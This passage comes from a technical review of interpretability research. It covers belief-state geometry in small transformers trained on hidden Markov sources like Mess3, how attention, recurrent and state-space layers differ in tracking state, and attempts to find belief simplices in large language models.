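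For $\alpha = 0.6$ and $x = 0.15$, the attention weights hardly depended on the tokens and fell with distance at nearly the predicted rate. The value vectors formed three clusters, one per token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The weight from the second position to the first was much larger than the weights between other neighbours, and the first value vector was correspondingly shorter. Token embeddings lay close to the origin. But the embeddings at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and Piotrowski and colleagues say they don't know why.

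After attention but before the MLP, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the constrained beliefs and differed visibly from the exact ones. Simplex (2025) says the theory works well for these activations, "though not perfectly". The constrained beliefs lie in a plane, but the two largest components explained only 89% of the variance in the activations. A third brought the total to 98.6%, so the activations also contain something the formula leaves out.

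The agreement on the rate of decay needs a harder test. Neighbouring tokens in Mess3 carry partly overlapping evidence, and the constrained update counts the overlap twice, which is why it gives 0.926 after a long run of a's. For long contexts at these parameter values, the weights of the additive rule with the smallest average squared error fall by a factor of about 0.47 per step. The preprint compares the attention weights only with 0.55. Comparing them with both numbers at larger values of $\alpha$, where the two are further apart, would show whether the layer adds independent corrections or has learned to allow for the overlap. It may not need to, since the MLP can still adjust the result.

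The MLP turned the constrained fractal into one that closely matched the exact beliefs. It works on each position separately, so it can use information from other positions only if attention has already moved it there. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the change as a continuous warping that stretches some regions and compresses others, and leave a full description to future work.

The correction must do more than stretch the plane. The constrained belief after bbba is (0.464, 0.472, 0.064), and after aaab it is (0.472, 0.464, 0.064). The exact beliefs are (0.441, 0.412, 0.147) and (0.412, 0.441, 0.147). The two points are close together after attention, so the correction has to move them apart and swap their order. The MLP could do this by also using the current token, which differs between the two contexts and whose embedding is still in the residual stream.

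Without any correction, a network that used the constrained belief after ab would have a next-token loss only about 0.0003 bits higher, but gradient descent still learned the correction.

### Why a negative eigenvalue calls for a second head

When $x$ is above 1/3, the source is more likely to move to any given other state than to stay where it is. An a then makes state 1 more likely now, less likely at the next step, and more likely again at the step after that. The eigenvalue $1-3x$ is negative, so its powers alternate in sign. At $x = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, an a changes the probability of state 1 by +0.267 at the current step, then by −0.133, +0.067, and −0.033 at the next three steps.

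One head can't produce this sequence because attention weights are never negative and a token's value vector is the same for every later position that attends to it. Two heads can, if their value vectors point in opposite directions and one attends to tokens an even number of steps back and the other to tokens an odd number of steps back. Within each head, the weight should be multiplied by $(1-3x)^2$ for every two steps further back.

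Piotrowski and colleagues trained networks with one head and with two. At $x = 0.5$, the one-head network predicted worse and its geometry was incomplete. The two-head network had opposite value vectors and alternating attention patterns, and its final geometry closely matched the exact beliefs. A single layer with two heads was enough to perform well at all the parameter settings they tried.

This is the best evidence for the derivation, because the prediction came from a three-by-three matrix and concerned a part that only transformers have. However, Piotrowski and colleagues note that the detailed correspondence breaks down when the first layer has many heads, since many combinations of heads can then produce the same sum.

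### When single tokens reveal nothing

RRXOR shows how much the derivation depends on the source. Suppose an observer sees only one token, a 0. If it was the first random bit of a group, the source then adds a second random bit that the observer doesn't see, so the exclusive-or of the two is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. The correction from every earlier token is therefore exactly zero. Good predictions on RRXOR still depend on earlier tokens, because pairs and triples of tokens carry information that no single token does.

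A transformer trained on RRXOR must therefore first combine tokens and then compute with the result, and the constrained update does not describe how it does this. This may be related to Shai and colleagues' finding that a probe recovered the RRXOR beliefs only from all the layers together.

Adding layers relaxes this restriction because a value vector in the second attention layer can depend on everything the first layer gathered at that position. In the version published at ICML 2025, Piotrowski and colleagues extended the analysis to transformers with several layers and showed that later layers refine the representation the first layer builds.

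Transformers divide the computation similarly on other tasks. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examines 45 trained transformers that infer an unseen common cause from its effects. In each, only one attention layer contributed to the inference. Its attention pattern depended only on position, and it roughly averaged the embeddings of two tokens. The correct belief took five values, but the belief after attention took only three, corresponding to evidence in one direction, evidence in the other, and evidence that cancelled out.

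### What recurrent and state-space layers can update exactly

The same method applies to any design: write down the operations that one layer allows, and compare them with the exact update. In Mess3, one can rewrite the constrained update as a recurrence,

$$r_d - \pi = 0.55\,(r_{d-1} - \pi) + (p_{z_d} - \pi).$$

This is a linear state-space layer with a constant decay of 0.55. Such a layer can compute the constrained beliefs exactly, so the intermediate fractal may not be unique to attention. A simple test would be to train a one-layer state-space model on Mess3 and look at its activations before the MLP.

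A layer with token-dependent transitions might do better. The exact update needs a division, but this can be postponed because the unnormalised vector $\pi T^{(x_1)}\cdots T^{(x_n)}$ changes linearly with each token, and dividing it by the sum of its entries gives the exact belief at any time. Whether the layer can compute this vector depends on which matrices it can multiply by.

Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a separate number, which amounts to a diagonal matrix. Diagonal matrices give the same product in any order. The Mess3 matrices don't, since ab and ba lead to different beliefs, so no choice of coordinates lets a Mamba layer multiply its state by them. Other linear recurrent networks use a diagonal matrix plus a matrix of rank one. That form fits Mess3 exactly:

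$$T^{(a)} = 0.55 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} + 0.15 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A layer able to use any such matrix could track the Mess3 belief exactly, apart from rounding error, though it would need to rescale its numbers because they shrink about threefold per token. DeltaNet's transition matrix, $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}$, is a restricted form of this matrix and cannot apply $T^{(a)}$ in one step.

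Vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs can approximate the normalised update directly, because each new state is a nonlinear function of the old one. They can also track the causal state of any source that has finitely many of them, since an LSTM can track the state of any finite-state machine.

In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that diagonal-plus-rank-one layers, including DeltaNet and RWKV-7, can solve problems as hard as multiplying a long series of matrices and checking whether an entry of the result is positive. Under standard assumptions, transformers and Mamba can't solve these problems. In the paper's experiments, nonlinear RNNs and the diagonal-plus-rank-one networks learned to multiply series of matrices, while transformers and Mamba failed.

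*Rational Transductors* (2026) directly gives the transformer a state that is a running product of matrices, one per token. Up to normalisation, this is the state of a GHMM.

None of this makes Mess3 hard for a transformer in practice, because old tokens soon stop affecting the prediction. The differences between architectures matter most for sources in which old tokens never lose their influence.

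### Parity and the sign of the eigenvalues

The Even Process can contain such stretches. Each 1 in a run flips the state, so the first 1 matters as much as the last. A linear layer can track the parity of the 1s with a single number, which it updates as follows:

$$h_t = \begin{cases} 1 - h_{t-1} & \text{if the token is 1,} \\ 0 & \text{if the token is 0.} \end{cases}$$

The first line multiplies the old state by −1. Mamba can't do that because its decay factor always lies between 0 and 1 (Bondaschi et al.). With a positive factor and the same input at every step, the state either grows without limit or converges to a fixed value. In finite precision, it soon stops changing, and from then on the layer gives the same output for odd and even numbers of 1s.

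Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove more generally that a linear recurrent network with finite precision can solve parity at every length only if the transition matrix in at least one layer has a negative or non-real eigenvalue. They widen the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. With this change, networks with diagonal transitions, trained on strings of up to 40 bits, improved from chance to perfect accuracy on strings of 40 to 256 bits. They also trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters using the wider range and found them stable and competitive.

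In DeltaNet, the change means letting $\beta_t$ go up to 2 instead of 1. Take $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The transition matrix is then

$$I - \beta k k^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\beta/2 & \beta/2 \\ \beta/2 & 1-\beta/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ it replaces both entries with their average and loses the difference between them, whereas $\beta = 2$ swaps them without losing information. Every permutation is a product of swaps, so allowing $\beta = 2$ lets the layer track much more than parity.

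*Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) shows that an SSM can compute parity on arbitrary strings only if the same layer has both token-dependent transitions and negative eigenvalues. If one layer has token-dependent transitions and another has fixed transitions with negative eigenvalues, the stack can count a string of 1s but can't compute parity in general.

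Attention heads and positive state-space layers thus have related trouble with alternating signs. For Mess3 with $x > 1/3$, a second attention head is enough to fix it. Adding channels to a state-space layer with fixed positive decay rates helps only up to a point, because a sum of $N$ decaying exponentials can change sign at most $N-1$ times. A few sign changes would be enough for Mess3, since the influence of old tokens fades, but not for parity, where it never fades.

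These theorems concern strings of every length, but long runs of 1s are rare in the Even Process. A network that failed to track whether the number of 1s was odd or even in runs longer than about twenty would still have almost the lowest possible loss, as would a predictor with a window of twenty tokens. The flaw would therefore be hard to detect from the network's loss on ordinary data.

### What fixed depth rules out

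A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential steps it performs doesn't grow with the length of the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that this makes circuit complexity a better guide to transformers than the classical theory of automata and grammars. Circuit complexity studies how the depth of a network of logic gates must grow with the length of its input.

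The complexity class TC⁰ contains problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, which may include majority votes over many inputs. In NC¹, circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has only a few inputs. Every TC⁰ problem is also in NC¹, and most researchers believe that some NC¹ problems are not in TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. Transformers fall within TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

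Keeping track of five objects while someone shuffles them is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, solves it in ten rounds for a thousand shuffles. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track the objects through any number of shuffles. Merrill and colleagues point out in the Olmo Hybrid paper that following a chess game in some notations is just as hard.

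Deeper computation takes longer. Merrill and colleagues estimate that for contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, logarithmic depth requires 16 to 20 sequential steps, while log-squared depth, which nonlinear RNNs probably need, requires 256 to 400. Linear recurrent networks come close to the lower range, which helps to explain their popularity. *M²RNN* (2026) proposes a nonlinear recurrent network with a matrix-valued state despite the extra steps, because tracking chess moves or evaluating programs can be as hard as the five-object problem.

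The limit on transformers applies to a single pass through the network. When a model writes out intermediate steps, each new token gives it another pass. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), this chain of thought lets transformers solve problems outside TC⁰, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

### Four levels of state tracking

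*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) replaces the single hard test with four levels, according to how a token may change the state. At the lowest level, a token may write a value once. At the second, it may overwrite a value. At the third, it may compute a new value from the old one, such as by adding 5 and taking the remainder. At the highest, it may swap two variables.

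Of the two earlier processes, the Golden Mean Process only needs overwriting, because a 1 always sets the state to A and a 0 always sets it to B. In the Even Process, a 1 flips the state, which requires the scheme's third level. The two processes have the same statistical complexity, but statistical complexity doesn't measure how hard the memory is to update. That difficulty depends on the architecture.

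StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the hierarchy, tests this with networks of 275 million parameters, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and evaluated on sequences of up to 64,000. The table compares transformers to Gated DeltaNet with and without negative eigenvalues.

| What a token can do | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet, positive only | Gated DeltaNet, both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
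| Write once | fails on longer sequences | works at all lengths | works at all lengths |
| Overwrite | fails on longer sequences | works at all lengths | works at all lengths |
| Change a value in terms of itself | fails on longer sequences | works at all lengths | works at all lengths |
| Swap two variables | not fully learned | works at training lengths only | works to about 10 times the training length |

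The sequence length at which the transformers failed depended on how they encoded position. Those with rotary position embeddings, a common scheme, kept working until roughly ten times the training length on the two easiest levels, while those with no position encoding failed as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet behaved like Gated DeltaNet.

The third row seems to contradict Grazzi and colleagues, since the networks with only positive eigenvalues succeeded on tasks that involve counting in cycles. The proposed explanation is that their proof assumes exact multiplication inside the recurrence, whereas a computer rounds each product. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* constructs a Gated DeltaNet with positive eigenvalues in which rounding makes the state alternate, so the network recognises strings of even length. It is unknown whether the trained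 networks use this mechanism, or how far up the hierarchy networks with positive eigenvalues can reach.

The last row shows a difference between what an architecture can represent and what it learns in training. In theory, Gated DeltaNet with eigenvalues of both signs can track any finite set of states at any length. The trained network did so only up to about ten times the lengths used in training.

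Pretraining on ordinary text leaves a larger gap. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo transformer and its hybrid counterpart reached only about 90% accuracy on overwriting and did no better than chance on swaps, at every length. The hybrid failed on swaps even though its recurrent layers can represent them. Four leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

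## Applying the method to large models

The networks in the experiments above learned from sources that researchers had defined, and most had more dimensions than they needed to represent the beliefs. For a language model trained on text, exact beliefs would need far more dimensions than the residual stream has. The source is also unknown, so researchers can't calculate the beliefs to look for.

### Choosing which distinctions to drop

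A predictor without enough memory has to lose some information about the future. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing messages, gives the smallest possible loss for each memory budget. Let $R$ be what the predictor remembers. Its predictive distortion is

$$d(R) = I[\text{past};\text{future} \mid R] = E - I[R;\text{future}],$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $E$ is the excess entropy. The distortion is zero if $R$ determines the causal state, and equals $E$ if $R$ contains nothing useful. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, point out that zero distortion costs $C_\mu$ bits, which is infinite for many processes and perhaps for most. They also show that one can calculate the trade-off by compressing causal states instead of raw pasts, whose number grows exponentially with length.

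The same amount of memory can reduce distortion much more for one process than for another. Storing the state takes 0.918 bits in both the Even Process and the Golden Mean Process, but it lowers the distortion by 0.918 bits in the first and by only 0.252 bits in the second. A device that tracks one of each but can't store both states in full should give priority to the Even Process.

The Simple Nonunifilar Source is a more typical case. Its causal states correspond to the number of 1s since the last 0, which has no upper limit, but a predictor can stop counting early. With both transition probabilities at one half, stopping early worsens prediction by the following amounts.

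| What the predictor remembers | Memory in bits | Loss above the optimum, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.133 |
| Whether the last token was 0 | 0.81 | 0.011 |
| Zero, one, or more 1s since the last 0 | 1.50 | 0.002 |
| Zero, one, two, or more | 1.98 | 0.0006 |
| The exact count | 2.71 | 0 |

The first 0.81 bits of memory remove 92% of the avoidable loss. To save memory, a predictor can merge long counts first, because they are rare and their forecasts are nearly the same.

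Dropping old tokens is the most familiar way to save memory, but it can work badly. In the Even Process, halving the distortion requires a window two tokens longer, which multiplies the number of possible windows to distinguish by about 2.6. Tracking the two causal states instead would remove the distortion entirely. In their 2017 paper, Marzen and Crutchfield compare windows with the boxes in belief space described earlier. The number of windows grows as a power of $1/d$, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large even when the process has finitely many causal states. With boxes, the exponent is at most the number of hidden states in the smallest generator. Each halving of the distortion then adds at most about as many bits of memory as the information dimension of the beliefs, which is similar to the box-counting dimension but gives common beliefs more weight.

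*Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited* (2019) uses such curves to evaluate prediction algorithms, including recurrent networks. It measures how often the prediction is right, but for language models, information matches the training loss more closely.

The rate-distortion curve has two problems when applied to large models. Calculating it requires knowing the source, which is unknown for natural text. It also measures memory in bits, whereas a residual stream is limited by its number of dimensions. Exact prediction of the Mess3 process, for example, requires infinitely many bits but only two dimensions. Rate-distortion theory therefore gives the least information a network with limited memory must lose, but not how to arrange the rest in a vector of fixed width.

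### Factoring a source into parts

Some sources allow a large saving in dimensions with no loss at all. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, consider sources made of several parts that run in parallel, each with its own hidden state. The parts are conditionally independent if the matrix for every token $x$ in the GHMM (the linear model of the process) is a tensor product,

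$$T^{(x)} = T_1^{(x)} \otimes T_2^{(x)} \otimes \cdots \otimes T_N^{(x)},$$

which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the next. In words, once the token is known, the belief about each part changes by its own rule, whatever the beliefs about the other parts. The parts can still influence each other through the tokens they produce.

Suppose two copies of the Simple Nonunifilar Source each emit one bit at a time, and each pair of bits forms one token. The observer's belief is (1/2, 1/2) for the first copy and (1/3, 2/3) for the second. The belief about the four joint states is the list of products, (1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/3). If the next token is 11, the two beliefs become (1/3, 2/3) and (1/4, 3/4), and the joint belief is again the list of products. A list of four probabilities has three free numbers, but two are enough to reconstruct this one, one from each copy's belief.

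With parts of dimensions $d_1, \dots, d_N$, and one dimension lost to normalisation each time, the two options need

$$\text{joint: } \prod_n d_n - 1, \qquad \text{factored: } \sum_n (d_n - 1).$$

Representing joint beliefs about five three-dimensional parts takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while representing separate beliefs about each part takes $5 \times 2 = 10$. A residual stream of width 480 has room for joint beliefs about five such parts or separate beliefs about 240.

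A linear probe can't show whether a network represents one joint distribution over all five parts or a separate belief about each. The belief about any one part is a sum of joint probabilities, and a sum is a linear operation, so a probe would recover all five beliefs from either representation. To distinguish the two, one has to count the dimensions that the activations occupy.

### What trained networks do

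Shai and colleagues built a data source from three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. Each of the 432 possible combinations of their outputs was a single token, and nothing in the training data identified the separate processes. They trained four-layer transformers on this data and measured how many principal components explained 95% of the variance in the activations after the last layer. The predicted number is 10 if the transformers represent the processes separately and about 135 if they represent them jointly.

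The count started near 100, fell below 10 early in training, and then settled at 11. The transformer in the main experiment had a width of 120, too narrow for the joint beliefs, but transformers of width 480 also factored, as did those trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens instead of 8.

The theory also predicts that each part gets its own subspace at right angles to the others. To test this, the researchers varied the outputs of one part while holding the other four fixed. The dimensions for the five parts added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the data together, so the subspaces were nearly but not exactly separate. In a second experiment, each part's behaviour depended on the outputs of the parts before it. This source is still conditionally independent because the token reveals all five outputs. The number of dimensions fell to 10.

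The output layer may explain the small count. When the parts are independent, a token's probability is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Each three-token part contributes two dimensions and each four-token part contributes three, so the correct log-probabilities vary in at most 12 dimensions. A transformer computes them linearly from its final vector, after a normalisation step, and the measurements were taken close to that point. A network that predicts well needs no more than about 12 directions there, however it represents beliefs in earlier layers. The token embeddings also had about 12 substantial directions, again with one small group per part. Measuring the middle layers as carefully would better test whether the computation itself is factored.

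### Factoring when it costs accuracy

A noisy source is more revealing, because factoring then loses information. The researchers replaced each token with probability $\varepsilon$ by a different one chosen at random. The observer doesn't know whether a given token is genuine, so its beliefs about the parts are no longer independent.

Suppose two parts each have two equally likely states. A genuine token would make the first state 90% likely for both parts, and a random one would change nothing. If the two explanations are equally likely, each part is in its first state with probability 0.7, and both are with probability

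$$0.5 \times 0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.53.$$

Separate beliefs about the two parts would give a joint probability of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. If the observer later learned that one part was in its first state, the token would be more likely to be genuine, and the probability that the other part was also in its first state should rise from 0.7 to 0.76. A factored representation cannot represent this dependence between the parts.

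The researchers tried noise levels from 0.1% to 50%. In every case the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At higher noise levels, they then slowly spread into more dimensions as the loss fell further. At noise levels up to 5% they stayed close to the noiseless pattern, and even at 50% the final pattern was closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

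Shai and colleagues take this as evidence of an inductive bias, meaning that the network and its training tend to reach some solutions before others. The result could also have a less specific explanation. When noise is low, separate beliefs already give most of the available reduction in loss, and gradient descent tends to find large reductions first.

 

The two explanations predict different results at high noise, where separate beliefs miss much of the gain. The networks still factored first in that case, which favours a real bias towards factoring.

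### Recurrent networks follow only in part

In the same study, Shai and colleagues trained two-layer vanilla RNNs and LSTMs on the five independent parts. A linear map recovered the beliefs about all five from every network, but the number of dimensions the activations occupied varied. In an RNN of width 32, ten components explained about 95% of the variance, as in the transformers. At width 64, it took about 16 components, and an LSTM of width 32 behaved much like that larger RNN. These networks were all too narrow to represent the joint beliefs. An RNN of width 256 was wide enough, but its activations were still closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. They leave open whether the difference from transformers comes from the training dynamics or from the network designs.

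Optimal prediction can't explain why the transformers prefer factored beliefs to joint ones. When the parts are conditionally independent, both kinds of belief give the same forecasts and therefore the same loss. Both also satisfy the proof for recurrent networks, which requires different states for pasts with different futures. When the parts are not conditionally independent, optimal prediction favours joint beliefs, but the transformers still began with factored ones. The preference must therefore come from gradient descent and from features of the design, such as a residual stream that adds up contributions and an output layer that adds up log-probabilities. Training used no explicit penalty on the weights, so the preference can't come from that.

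They conjecture that the pressure to factor will be extreme in the largest models, since the space saved grows exponentially with the number of parts. That is plausible, but a model's need to save space doesn't guarantee that text divides into parts that are close to conditionally independent. In their source, every clean token reveals the output of every part. A word in a novel reveals much less about the plot, the speaker's mood and the grammar of the sentence, and it often leaves beliefs about them dependent on one another.

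### A search for triangles in Gemma-2-9B

Even when the process that generates the text is unknown, one can search a language model's activations for the shapes that beliefs would produce. Levinson searched layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, starting with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This one had 16,384 directions, or features, of which about 68 were active on a typical token.

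An algorithm grouped features whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace, forming 512 groups in one run and 768 in another. For each group, a second network approximated the group's contribution to the activations as a mixture of a few points, the corners of a simplex. Levinson kept the groups for which the fit improved clearly as corners were added, up to at least three, and then levelled off. Thirteen candidates remained, eleven with three corners and two with four. Random groups of features went through the same screening, and three passed.

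A group of features can form a simplex without representing beliefs. Suppose one feature responds to legal text, another to recipes and a third to computer code. Together they may fill out a triangle, even though each token activates only one of them and no point inside the triangle represents uncertainty. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. The test for it compares two linear predictions of the model's log-probabilities for 50 tokens, one from a point's coordinates in the simplex and the other from the best single feature in the group. If the coordinates represent a real mixture, they should predict better than the single feature.

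| Where the test points lie | Candidates that passed, of 13 | Random groups that passed, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Near the corners | 3 | 0 |
| Inside the simplex | 4 | 0 |
| At least one of the two | 5 | 0 |

Two candidates passed both tests. The contrast with the random groups is suggestive but weak, because there were only three random groups. If candidates and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall on candidates about 29% of the time. The very small p-values for individual candidates add little, because they were calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, though the tokens' log-probabilities come from the same contexts and tend to move together.

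The comparison also favours the simplex, because the simplex has at least two free coordinates and is compared with only one feature. Comparing it with a pair of features from the same group would be fairer.

One of the two best candidates, a group of 26 features, passed both tests, but its corners had no clear meaning, so Levinson couldn't test it by steering. The other, a group of six, seems to track grammatical person and had the highest steering score, but a second language model could hardly recognise the text at its second-person corner, where most of the near-corner examples lay. If this group's coordinates represented a belief, they should predict better than any single feature inside the triangle, where a reader would be unsure who is speaking. Instead, they predicted nothing there ($R^2 = -0.003$), while the best single feature reached 0.093.

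Levinson had first tried the method on a small transformer trained on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. It found all five without supervision, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61 (range 0.31 to 0.89), so it can find beliefs where they exist, though imperfectly. The Gemma results justify a closer look at five groups, but Levinson claims only preliminary evidence.

### Planting a source inside ordinary text

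Researchers can work around the unknown source by adding a known one. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used Gemma-2-2B to write 400,000 short documents while steering it, at each token, along one of eight unrelated feature directions. The active direction followed a Markov chain on a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours. The documents read like rough web text but contain a hidden variable with eight states.

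The correct belief about this variable is calculable, because anyone with the steered model can work out how likely each token was under each direction:

$$b_t(j) \propto \sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\, T_{ij} \Pr\nolimits_j(x_t \mid \text{text so far}).$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from direction $i$ to direction $j$, and $\Pr_j$ is the model's forecast when steered along $j$. Nothing else about the text needs to be known.

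Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone and fitted a probe to its activations. The best layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe picked the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. On their own, these results look like evidence of a belief state in a fairly realistic setting.

The control was a second transformer trained on text with the same eight directions, except that each change could lead to any of the other seven. It had no ring to learn, but it still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the first transformer's fit therefore comes from recognising the active direction, and only 0.08 comes from having learned which directions can follow it. When Jerpelea tested only the tokens before the first change, where the ring can't help, the two networks did equally well, which supports this explanation.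 The search in Gemma-2-9B could not include this kind of control.

The experiment contains a second look-alike. In the first network, the average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the correct order. Averaging alone could produce such a ring, because activations shortly after a change of state may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When the tokens shortly after a change were excluded, the ring disappeared from the two main components. A more specific fit still found a ring that explained 38% of the variance between the averages, and the true order fitted better than all 2,519 alternatives. This ring describes how the network arranges the states, which is different from its beliefs about them.

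### Known sources in the prompt

Researchers can also leave the model as it is and put data from a known source in the prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's forecast closely matched the distribution. Its activations lay along a smooth curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700, and along another curve as the spread varied.

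They conclude that a single linear direction often doesn't adequately describe a belief. Probes for particular means worked well, but a probe that separated two neighbouring means worked less and less well further along the curve. Steering in a straight line from the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 made the forecast much too wide, instead of producing a normal distribution around 500. Steering along the curve preserved the forecast's shape.

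The experiment rules out the simple idea that the mean has one direction, but it is consistent with a linear representation of beliefs. In such a representation, the point halfway between two predictive vectors stands for an even mixture of their forecasts. An even mixture of normal distributions with means 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100 has two humps and a standard deviation of about 224, so it is not a normal distribution around 500. Even in an ideal belief geometry, then, the normal distributions would lie on a curve, and a straight line between two of them would pass through wider forecasts.

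When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through the prompt, the model's forecast moved to the new mean quickly but stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. We would expect an observer who allows for changes to become more uncertain after a jump. How much more uncertain it should become depends on how often such changes occurred in the training text, which nobody knows.

The shape of a model's activations is weaker evidence of belief states when the correct beliefs are harder to calculate. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* tracks the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processes short stories and finds that they trace paths across a curved map of emotions. The company interprets each point as a belief state. But no one has calculated what an ideal reader should believe after each sentence, and the activations would also trace paths if the model only registered the current mood.

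### Working from the outputs alone

We can compute a model's forecasts even when we don't have access to the source of its data. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) constructs a table of these forecasts similar to the Hankel matrix, whose rank is the smallest number of dimensions a GHMM needs. Each row is a past, and each column is a possible continuation followed by one more token. The entry is the model's log-probability for that token given the past and the continuation, shifted so that the average over the vocabulary is zero. The method works for any architecture because it uses only the model's outputs.

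In a range of open models, a table of much lower rank approximated the full one well. The error fell as a power law with the rank, and the law stayed nearly the same as the tables grew. This low-rank structure was absent at the start of training but appeared early. The researchers also used it to generate text. They expressed a prompt as a weighted combination of unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts, and generated coherent continuations of it by querying the model only on those other prompts.

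*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines a model's logit rank as the highest rank that any such table can have. A model of low logit rank is essentially equivalent to a simple recurrent network. Each token applies its own linear map plus a constant to the network's state, and a softmax turns the state into a forecast. A GHMM has the same kind of update but gives probabilities directly.

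When a source has independent parts, their probabilities multiply, and so do the ranks of their Hankel matrices. For example, five parts of rank 3 give a rank of 243. Log-probabilities add instead, so the logit rank of the whole is at most the sum of the logit ranks of the parts. We would therefore expect low logit rank in real models if text had many nearly independent parts, but low logit rank doesn't prove that it does, because other sources can have low logit rank too.

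### What would count as a failed prediction

With so many unknowns, a researcher can easily explain away any bad result. If a probe finds no belief geometry in a language model, the researcher may have guessed the wrong source, the beliefs may be present in nonlinear form, or the model may have dropped them to save space. Even on Mess3, where the beliefs are known, Farrugia-Roberts found that the model's representation differed slightly from them at the end of a very long training run. A prediction about a large model can be proved wrong only if the researcher chooses the candidate source and the standard of success beforehand.

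*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. This is a good reason not to treat a model's stated probabilities as its belief states. The result doesn't refute the theory, because the theory concerns forecasts of text. People often update their beliefs badly, and an ideal predictor of their writing would reproduce their mistakes.

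Part of the theory becomes impossible to refute if we apply it to the model's own outputs instead of the unknown source of the text. Any network that outputs next-token probabilities defines a stochastic process with its own causal states. If the network is recurrent, its internal states must distinguish those causal states, however badly the network predicts text.

Shai and colleagues proposed a stronger hypothesis in 2024, that a transformer's residual stream at each position contains the information about the whole future. This hypothesis can be false. To test it, a researcher could collect pairs of contexts after which the model gives the same next-token forecast but different forecasts for later tokens, as in Random-Random-XOR. If the activations at the last position didn't differ in a way that predicted the later forecasts on new pairs, the hypothesis would be false for that model,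 but the theorem would still hold because it requires less of a transformer.

For a candidate simplex like those in Gemma-2-9B, the theory also predicts that, with the rest of the context held fixed, the model's forecast at a point inside the simplex should be the weighted average of its forecasts at the corners. If a token has probability 0.9 at one corner and 0.1 at another, its probability halfway between them should be 0.5. A representation that is linear in log-probabilities would give 0.3 before normalisation. Levinson's test predicted log-probabilities, so it didn't check this relation.

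The theory also predicts that, if the coordinates are a belief, one set of matrices describes how each token changes them. Matrices fitted to some documents should therefore work on others. Features that merely tile a region need not follow such a rule. If the fitted matrices predicted the next point no better than the new token alone, the candidate would not be a belief state in the theory's sense, even if its points formed a clear triangle.

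## Judging whether a finding carries over to a new design

Every circuit, probe and belief triangle comes from a particular network, and the next model may have different layers, a different tokenizer or a different training objective. How much of a finding still applies to the new model depends largely on what kind of explanation it is.

### Two explanations of the same behaviour

In the earlier example, "Mr." always comes before "Dursley" in one source and before "Wonka" in the other. Any network that predicts sequences from both sources well must carry information about which name has appeared. This explanation uses only the statistics of the data, so it applies to transformers, GRUs and designs not yet built. But it doesn't show where in the network the information is, and it gives no prediction for a new name such as Smith.

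A circuit explanation fills some of those gaps. If an induction head does the copying in a transformer, the copying should extend to Smith, and switching off the head should stop it. But this explanation doesn't apply to the GRU or show why the loss falls in the same way in both networks.

Circuit work is better than computational mechanics for finding errors and shortcuts. Computational mechanics describes an ideal predictor, and a network's departures from that ideal appear only as extra loss. For example, the transformers trained on the shortest taxi routes through Manhattan produced valid turns but usually failed after detours. The theory defines what consistent tracking would have required, but finding the shortcut they used would require examining those particular networks.

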